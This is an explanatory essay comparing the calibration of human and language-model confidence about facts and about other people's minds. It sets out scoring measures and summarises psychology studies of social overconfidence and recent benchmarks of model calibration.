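# Are AI systems as well calibrated about other minds as about facts?

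## What does it mean for confidence about a fact or a mind to be calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had disagreed about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. The Brier score, named after him, is still in common use. Researchers now also test the calibration of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these systems to look up facts and to guess what other people believe, choose and want. A model that is well calibrated about capital cities may not be well calibrated about people.

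Suppose a model is 90% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and also 90% confident that Maria, a nurse whose situation a user has described, will turn down a job offer. Canberra is the capital, and suppose Maria does turn down the job. Neither outcome shows that 90% was the right figure, because a model that was 60% or 99% confident in the same two claims would have been equally right about both.

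Calibration has to be tested over many claims. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard requirement that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. More generally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. We can judge the model's 90% confidence about Canberra by counting how many of its other 90% claims about facts are correct, and its 90% confidence about Maria by doing the same for its claims about people. If 90% of the claims about facts are correct but only 70% of those about people are, the model is calibrated about facts at that confidence level and overconfident about people.

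### Scoring a set of predictions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It was 90% confident in 50 of its answers, of which 40 were right, and 60% confident in the other 50, of which 30 were right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 70%. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, which here is 5 percentage points.

An average like that can hide errors in opposite directions, so many studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and no finite set of answers is large enough to check every value separately. Guo and colleagues therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

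ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of predictions, and n_b is the number in bin b. In the example, the 90% bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.10, and the 60% bin has no gap. Each bin contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

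Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence_i − outcome_i)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.205, and lower scores are better.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC in the example is 0.62.

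These measures can disagree badly. The table compares that model with two others, all of which get 70 answers out of 100 right.

| Confidence attached | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50 answers (40 right), 60% to 50 (30 right) | 75% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% to every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 95% to every right answer, 85% to every wrong one | 92% | 0.29 | 0.219 | 1 |

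The model that attaches 70% to everything has a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out the same flaw in a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% each time. The model in the bottom row separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, but every answer it rates at 85% is wrong. A user can easily correct for this by discarding every answer rated below 90%, which leaves only right ones. No relabelling can make the constant 70% useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both faults, which is why the three models score so similarly on it.

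Real data show the same split. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, predicted whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. A baseline that used only each reader's past share of likes was better calibrated than a small open model, Ministral 3 3B, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.165. The model had the higher AUROC, 0.613 against 0.549. However, their AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate likes from dislikes, not right predictions from wrong ones. The model ranked likes above dislikes better than chance, but only 49% of its predictions were right.

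Accuracy also affects the scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q is 0.9 and the model gets 80% of factual questions right but 60% of questions about people, its ECE is 0.10 on the factual questions and 0.30 on the questions about people. Its Brier score is 0.17 on the first set and 0.33 on the second, although its confidence is the same on both. The larger error is real, because a calibrated model would have been less confident on the questions about people. But the same error would have appeared on any equally hard set of questions, whatever their subject. Psychologists call a similar pattern in humans the hard-easy effect, the tendency for overconfidence to be large on hard questions and small or reversed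 on easy ones.

### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest of the three common ways to obtain a model's confidence is to ask for it. Tian and colleagues prompted models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probability is the model's verbalised confidence.

A researcher with access to the model's internals can use token probabilities instead. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every candidate for the next one. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher can use the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. They can also show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True".

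The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often it gives its most common answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) divides that count by the number of samples, so a model that answers "Canberra" eight times out of ten has a confidence of 80%.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a language model's probabilities can represent three different quantities, depending on whether the model is continuing text, predicting an outcome or reporting the odds. Their example is a coin that favours heads. When a model continues a sentence about the coin, its token probabilities reflect how people write about coins. When the task is to predict the next toss, accuracy is highest if the model answers "heads" every time, so the probability of that word should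 approach 1 however slight the bias. Only an explicit report of the odds is meant to estimate the coin's bias. On their view, researchers who describe token probabilities as overconfident are often making a category error. This is a good argument about what the numbers ought to mean, but it doesn't show that stated probabilities are accurate, and Wagner and Abend concede that these are often poorly calibrated.

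Studies conflict on which method works best. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models of 2023, often with about half the ECE. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The models, including o1-preview, consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. But when the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the methods on 50 hard science questions, too few to make any of the differences it found secure. Agreement among repeated answers tracked correctness most closely, while stated confidence was better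 for choosing which answers to withhold.

Even a single method can give very different confidence figures. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower expected calibration error.

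Pooling results from different methods can therefore mislead. If one study measures a model's confidence about facts from token probabilities, and another measures its confidence about people by asking for percentages, a gap between their results may come entirely from the difference in method. A fair comparison needs the same model, the same method and closely matched prompts for both facts and minds.

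### What counts as right about a mind

All of these scores need an answer key. Making a good key for facts takes work but is possible. Wei and colleagues accepted only questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify "which city" or "which company", because otherwise both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct. Two people also had to independently reach the same answer. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so even a perfect model could score slightly below 100%.

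Claims about minds rest on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They chose the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions. Their examples included intention, belief, doubt, guessing and liking. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the disagreement over whether language models have this ability to two meanings of the term. Some researchers require only that a model give the answers people give, while others require that it reach them by the same kind of computation. Calibration concerns only the answers, so it can be measured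 without settling that disagreement.

"Other minds" covers at least five different targets, and the answer key changes from one to the next.

A story can fix what a character believes. In the classic Sally-Anne test, as Hu and colleagues tell it, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Sally will look for it on the table, because she did not see Anne move it. This answer follows from the text and is about as definite as the capital of Australia, so the ordinary scores apply unchanged.

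A model may also have to judge how sure someone is. Sally may be certain about the table, or she may half suspect Anne. The correct answer is the level of confidence the person reports or, for an invented character, the level that human readers typically infer. If a model estimates with 90% confidence that Sally is 60% sure, the 60% describes Sally, and its error is its distance from the correct level. The 90% describes the model's own reliability, and testing it requires a tolerance, such as counting every estimate within ten points as right.

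Once Maria has decided, the answer key for a prediction of her choice is what she did. Before she decides, there may be no single correct prediction. Schwager and colleagues write that human behaviour "offers no resolvable target", since an action is one draw from the choices a person could plausibly have made. If Maria would refuse seven times in ten in her circumstances, the best prediction is that she refuses and the right confidence is 70%. A confidence of 90% is too high even if she does refuse. On a large set of such cases, no model could expect to be right more than 70% of the time or to have a Brier score below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whereas a perfect model scores 0 on facts. The best possible model could still have an ECE of 0 on both choices and facts, because unpredictability limits accuracy but doesn't prevent calibration. One rough guide to the limit on accuracy is test-retest agreement,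 which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later.

Nobody can rerun Maria's week ten times, so it is fair to ask whether the 70% exists at all. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) suggests comparing forecasts with outcomes without assuming that there are true probabilities behind them. Dawid also shows that the basic test is easy to pass. Where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes, and so does one who predicts every day correctly. Dawid's stronger test requires forecasts to match outcomes within any subset that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. For Maria, such a subset might be nurses with young children, or people who have refused similar offers before.

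Passing this test still does not give Maria a probability of her own. A model given only her profession might be calibrated at 60%, while one given her full work history might be calibrated at 90%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Maria belongs to many groups, and each can give a different figure. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes the related point that calibration within a group determines what a score means on average, but not the probability for any one member. More information about Canberra pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, but Dawid sees little evidence that the figure for a person settles on any value as details accumulate.

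If the question is how a group would answer, a model's confidence should be graded against the share of people who give each answer, not against the majority answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using borderline cases in which 100 people each judged how one sentence bears on another. The paper tests an oracle that reproduces the human split exactly. The oracle's top answer always matched the majority, but its average confidence was only about 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. The paper proposes measuring the distance between the predicted and human distributions instead, as half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. If a survey finds 60%, 30% and 10% and a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.10.

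Wagner and Abend object that the share of people who say something is not the chance that it is true. If a tenth of a population says the Earth is flat, a model should not put 10% on a flat Earth. They are right about the fact, but 10% is the correct forecast of how much of that population will say the Earth is flat. The distinction also matters when researchers measure a model's confidence by repeating a question. If the model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 repeats, a researcher could read that as 70% confidence in "yes" or as an estimate that 70% of people would say it, and can tell which only from the design of the study.

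When a model predicts what a user wants, only the user can supply the correct answer, by saying so, by picking between drafts or by accepting a result. These signals can conflict, and someone in a hurry may accept a draft that misses the point. A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a helpful reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates predicting another agent's mental states or behaviour from adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction. A model might be 90% confident that a user wants a short answer, be right, and still write a long one. What the user wants can also change, since people sometimes work it out by looking at what the model has produced, whereas a model's answer can't change which city is the capital of Australia.

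## Are people more overconfident about each other than about facts?

People are overconfident when they predict what someone they know will do, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points. They are also overconfident about general knowledge, often by a similar amount. It is unclear whether they are more overconfident about people when the questions are equally hard, because psychologists have mostly studied the two separately.

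### Predicting what a peer will do

The best-known experiments come from the psychologist Lee Ross and his collaborators. Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, asked people to predict which of two responses a particular peer would give and to estimate how likely the prediction was to be right, then checked the predictions against the peers' own responses. The five studies covered hypothetical dilemmas, situations staged in the laboratory and everyday behaviour.

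Accuracy fell well short of confidence on every type of question. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 points across these studies and a companion paper by Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross (1990), which also covered people's predictions about themselves. The experiments collected more than 10,000 judgments.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Overconfidence* (2016) describes a study in which some participants predicted a roommate's responses and others predicted those of a student they had just met and interviewed. Both groups overestimated their accuracy.

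People who say they are 80% confident may not believe that number, so the fifth study let participants bet either on their own prediction or on a lottery. Someone who believes a prediction is 80% likely to be right should prefer to bet on it over a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not over one with a 90% chance. Dunning and colleagues concluded from the choices that participants had meant the confidence they stated.

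Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports experiments with Chip Heath in which people who felt knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event that seemed just as likely to pay off. In effect, they paid a 20% premium to bet on themselves. A student who feels she knows her roommate might therefore bet on her prediction without quite believing the confidence level she stated. The gambling check is better evidence that people took their stated confidence seriously than that it exactly matched what they believed.

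Dunning and colleagues traced the overconfidence to two sources. Overconfidence generally rose with confidence, and people did worst when they predicted something most people would not do. Tversky describes how this worked in the interview experiments. One question was whether the interviewee would choose a free subscription to *Playboy* or to the *New York Review of Books*. The researchers told the predictors the base rate, which was that 68% of earlier respondents had preferred *Playboy*.

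Suppose a predictor finds the interviewee bookish and is 80% confident that they would choose the *Review*. Only 32% of people choose it, so the odds start at about 2 to 1 against. To justify 80% confidence, a bookish manner would have to be 8.5 times as common among people who choose the *Review* as among those who choose *Playboy*. Few impressions from a short interview are that informative. Participants were slightly underconfident when they predicted a response that at least three-quarters of people gave, but greatly overconfident when they predicted one that at most a quarter gave.

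### Strong impressions from thin evidence

Dale Griffin, who co-wrote both 1990 papers, and Amos Tversky proposed a more general explanation. They argued that people pay too much attention to how striking the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. To test this, they told students that a coin was biased to land on one side three times out of five when spun, but not which side. The students then saw the results of some spins and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads.

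Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 both have a surplus of five, so both give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The students' median confidence was 92.5% after the five spins and 60% after the 33.

An impression formed in a brief meeting, like the five straight heads, is often vivid but based on little evidence. Tversky adds that people underestimate how erratic a single action can be. Someone who has learned a friend's habits over many years may still have only a modest chance of predicting one particular choice.

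Social psychologists also attribute this overconfidence to unexamined assumptions about the situation. To predict whether Maria, the nurse from the previous section, will accept a job offer, a friend has to imagine the offer as Maria sees it. If the friend is thinking of the higher salary and Maria is thinking of the night shifts, the friend could understand her character perfectly and still predict wrongly. People tend to assume that they see a situation as it is, so their confidence doesn't allow for the chance that the other person sees it differently.

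### Other people and oneself

Griffin and Tversky also compared predictions about others with predictions about oneself. Twenty-five students who did not know each other held five-minute interviews and then played a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could offer to merge companies with a partner or try to take over the partner's company. A takeover had a high payoff if the partner had offered a merger. Before playing, each student saw 20 sets of payoffs and predicted their own move for ten of them and the other student's move for the rest.

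The students were about equally confident in both kinds of prediction, at 84% for themselves and 83% for the other person. They were right 81% of the time about themselves but only 68% of the time about the other person. They were therefore overconfident by 3 points about themselves and by 15 points about the other person.

This comparison uses the same people and the same game, but it compares predictions about oneself with predictions about someone else, rather than predictions about people with predictions about facts. The students also had an advantage when they predicted themselves, because they could make a prediction come true by acting on it. But Tversky cites the paper by Vallone and colleagues as evidence that people can be quite overconfident about their own behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

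Other research finds that people predict others more accurately than themselves. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly argues that people forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

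These results can be reconciled. The article says people roughly understand how human beings generally behave, which helps them predict what peers will do. Dunning and colleagues found that participants were most overconfident when their predictions departed from that general pattern because of what they thought they knew about one person. Neither Buehler's estimates of completion times nor the accuracy of forecasts about peers shows whether people's stated probabilities are calibrated.

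### How this compares with general knowledge

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff did much of the early work on calibration outside social prediction. In one of their 1977 experiments, which Plous describes, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. In another, people used market reports to predict whether stocks would rise or fall. The table compares these results with those from Griffin and Tversky's game.

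| What people judged | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of children's drawings | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
| Movement of stock prices | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
| Another student's moves | 83% | 68% | 15 points |
| One's own moves | 84% | 81% | 3 points |

People were as overconfident about the drawings as about another student. But the drawings were much harder to judge, so the hard-easy effect (people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions) could explain much of the overconfidence about them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence of about 15 to 20 points when accuracy was near 50%, and very little when it was around 80%. A straight line between those results gives about 7 points of overconfidence at 68%, the students' accuracy about each other. By this estimate, the students were about twice as overconfident about each other as people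 are about equally hard questions on other subjects.

Another estimate suggests that people are almost equally overconfident about each other and about facts. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise typical results for general knowledge: people are right about 60% of the time when they are 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they are 90% confident. Linear interpolation between those figures implies that people who are 83% confident would be right about 70% of the time, close to the 68% of the time that the students were right about each other.

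So the answer depends on whether we match questions about other people with questions about facts by accuracy or by confidence. Both estimates also compare different people answering different questions, so I would not put much weight on either.

People are overconfident about facts. Koriat and colleagues report that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were absolutely certain. Plous describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which 39 of 42 people were willing to bet money on answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1 of being right. At those odds, no more than about 2% of the answers should have been wrong, but in a later version with 19 people, the error rate was 12%. Plous also cites work by Ronis and Yates suggesting that general-knowledge questions tend to produce more overconfidence than other kinds of judgment.

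A better test would give the same people questions about facts and about their peers, matched for difficulty. Psychologists do not seem to have run this test, but they have done something similar with general knowledge and reasoning. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) reports four studies that used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

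In the first two studies, participants were as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the puzzles. The later studies attributed this to the intuitive appeal of the wrong answer. The same group of people can therefore be better calibrated on one type of question than on another. People might make the same sort of error in predictions about others when a vivid impression suggests an answer, but these studies did not test that.

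Practice with feedback may affect overconfidence more than whether the judgment is about people or facts. Plous notes that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. Most people rarely get such systematic feedback on their guesses about friends and colleagues.

### Does knowing someone longer help?

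Getting to know someone seems to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) studied dating couples who had been together for 3 weeks to 6 years. One partner answered questionnaires about their sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. The other predicted those answers and rated their confidence in the predictions.

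The predictors did better than chance but much worse than they thought. On the 37 questions about activities, they believed they had exactly matched their partner's answer 21.8 times on average (59%), but they had done so only 10.8 times (29%), which is 30 points of overconfidence. Their ratings of confidence in the predictions themselves averaged about 80%, which would make the gap 51 points. Some of them may have counted a near miss as accurate when giving those ratings, so the comparison based on exact matches is fairer. Neither gap is comparable with the 10 to 15 points in the 1990 studies, where each question had only two possible answers.

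People more involved in their relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires. Those who had been together longer were more confident only about sexual history. Neither group was better at predicting the pattern of a partner's answers. However, on an alternative measure, which compared average scores across couples, more involved people were more accurate about activities.

Couples who understand each other badly may also break up sooner, so Swann and Gill followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, the roommates' average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between their predictions and the real answers rose from 0.42 to 0.47, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With only 40 people, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. The study supports the view that confidence grows faster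 than accuracy, but it doesn't show that roommates learn nothing about each other.

Swann and Gill's explanation is that people judge how well they know someone by how rich their impression of that person is. For example, learning that a partner goes to church and gives to charity adds to someone's impression, and might make them more confident that the partner has had few sexual partners, even if the facts are unrelated. In a third study, of 55 people in relationships, those who described their partners in more detail and answered questions about them faster were more confident.

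The same thing can happen when people have only read about someone. In a 1965 experiment that Plous describes, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study of a man called Joseph Kidd, in four parts. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him. After the first part, their average confidence was 33% and their accuracy was 26%, when guessing would have given 20%. Their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident.

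More recent evidence is thinner. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025), 414 undergraduates predicted their instructor's favourite songs and then estimated how well they and their classmates had done. Students generally overestimated their own scores and thought they had beaten their peers. The underconfident students had got everything right and the overconfident ones everything wrong, which the paper presents as unusual. But at least part of this pattern comes from the limits of the scale, because a student with a perfect score can't overestimate it and one with a score of zero can't underestimate it.

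### Imagining another person's view, or asking

A common piece of advice is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of social understanding to 336 people, and 68% predicted that following this advice would make participants more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent benefit.

The first 15 experiments used tests with strangers, such as reading emotions from faces and telling real smiles from fake ones. The main comparison was between people who received no special instructions and people told to imagine being the person they were judging. The second group tried harder to do this, but scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The drop was not consistent across experiments, so it is safer to conclude that imagining did not help. It occasionally made people more confident.

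Imagining another person's perspective did make people rely less on their own, but someone who stops assuming that a friend agrees with them still has to work out what the friend thinks. Later experiments with friends and spouses also found no reliable improvement in accuracy, although these participants knew much more about each other.

In the final experiment, some participants could talk to the other person about the questions. This made them more accurate, because it gave them new information, but their confidence did not increase correspondingly. People can therefore misjudge which methods work, and trust a guess as much as an answer they have heard directly.

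Asking helps only if the other person tells the truth. In one of the 15 experiments with strangers, 81 people watched ten videos of someone answering a personal question, half of them with lies. Imagining oneself as the speaker did not help people spot the lies. Swann and Gill cite earlier research in which people could not tell when others were lying about their sexual history. They worried that someone who judged a partner's HIV risk by personality could grow more confident in a liar just by getting to know them better.

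## How well calibrated are language models about facts and events?

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard factual questions and underconfident on easy ones. Recent models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 to 0.05 on trivia that they mostly get right. Older models have had an ECE above 0.5 on logic puzzles that they mostly got wrong. For real-world events, the ECE is usually between 0.04 and 0.25.

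Early studies suggested that calibration would improve as models grew. According to Wei and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with more computing power gave better-calibrated probabilities that a statement was true. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SimpleQA in 2024, where GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. But even the larger models were overconfident, and o1-preview got only 43% of the questions right.

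### Easy questions and hard ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. These averages combine large errors in both directions, as the results for two OpenAI models show.

| Questions | GPT-4o: right | Confidence | ECE | o3: right | Confidence | ECE |
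|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no trivia | 85% | 93% | 0.08 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 |
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 0.05 | 98% | 83% | 0.15 |
| Reading comprehension | 93% | 79% | 0.15 | 98% | 76% | 0.22 |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 0.50 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| Age at death | 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 54% | 54% | 0.03 |

GPT-4o got most of the logic puzzles wrong and nearly all of the reading questions right, but it was more confident about the puzzles. o3 solved almost every puzzle but was only 82% confident in its answers.

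This is the hard-easy effect that psychologists find in people. Michael and colleagues think noise explains much of it. Accuracy falls as questions get harder, and if confidence only loosely follows accuracy, confidence falls less.

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and estimates how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The researchers vary the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin of error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

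They don't need to follow any real person, because US life tables give the chance of dying at each age. If a model guesses age k with a margin of r years, its true probability of being right is

P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the probability that someone of the stated sex and age lives to age i, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Most tests record only whether each answer was right, but LifeEval gives the exact probability that each answer is right, which the model's confidence should match. Nobody can give such a probability for Maria's decision about the job.

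The best possible guesses would have been right 57% of the time, and all but one of the models reached 53% to 55%, so most of the error was in the models' confidence. With a margin of one year, they were 34% confident on average, when the true probability was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, when it was 92%.

The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rose as questions got harder. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, a slope of 1 means its confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means its confidence falls exactly as fast as its accuracy. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

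The life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers, and it found clear use of specific figures from the tables in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, the three best-calibrated models on LifeEval. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where its answers showed no sign of memorisation, so a model can do well on this test without having memorised the tables.

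### Compared with people

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models and people the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions. A program generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. All five models were overconfident, from about 20 percentage points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. The people, recruited online, were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overconfident by only 4 points (70% confident and 66% right).

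When they were completely certain, people were right 81% of the time, and the three most accurate models were right 80% to 86% of the time. People were better calibrated at lower confidence. When they said their answer was a coin flip, they were right 54% of the time. But when the confidence of GPT-4o or o1 dropped by 10 points, accuracy dropped by about 25 points, so answers these models gave with 90% confidence were right only about 55% to 60% of the time.

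The students in Griffin and Tversky's game, from the previous section, judged each other about as accurately as these participants answered the reasoning questions, but the students were overconfident by 15 points and these participants by only 4. This is some evidence that people are more overconfident about each other than about equally hard questions on other subjects. However, the two groups did very different tasks, decades apart.

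The best models may since have caught up with people. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. But the human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is a weak benchmark for people in general.

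The same test shows how much recent models differ. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other models. The two groups also differed in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

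Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared each of six open reasoning models with an ordinary model built on the same base. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-Instruct was right 72% of the time with an ECE of 0.129, while a reasoning version was right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. Because the two were almost equally accurate, the hard-easy effect cannot explain the difference in calibration.

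The researchers also stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but the ordinary models' calibration did not. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the parts where a model considered alternatives or backtracked. Ordinary models became better calibrated when they were given examples of this style of reasoning.

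Considering several possible answers should help a model's calibration, because it gives the model some evidence about how close the alternatives were. But more reasoning does not always improve calibration. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

### How much to trust the low figures

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest recent calibration errors on factual questions. On 99 TriviaQA questions, DeepSeek Flash had an ECE of 0.029 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.048. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937.

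These figures are fragile because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer the automatic grader had marked wrong and found that several were right. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. The corrections were sensible, but the researchers don't report checking the answers marked right, so the process could only make overconfident models look better.

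The wording of the question also affected the models' confidence. When the researchers showed DeepSeek its own answers and asked how likely they were to be true, the model became underconfident and its ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.133. Rephrasing that question moved the two models' confidence by another 4 to 8 points on average.

A model that is highly confident in every answer also looks better calibrated than it is when the questions are easy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, rated almost all its answers at 90% to 100%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The models in that study were right far less often than their confidence implied.

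### Future events

A model can't have memorised the result of an event that happened after its training ended. In forecasting studies, a model usually estimates the probability that each event will happen, and the ECE compares these estimates with how often the events happen.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel gave five models each question and its settlement rules, but no news. Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and Brier scores from 0.227 to 0.433. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 reasoned at great length and did worst.

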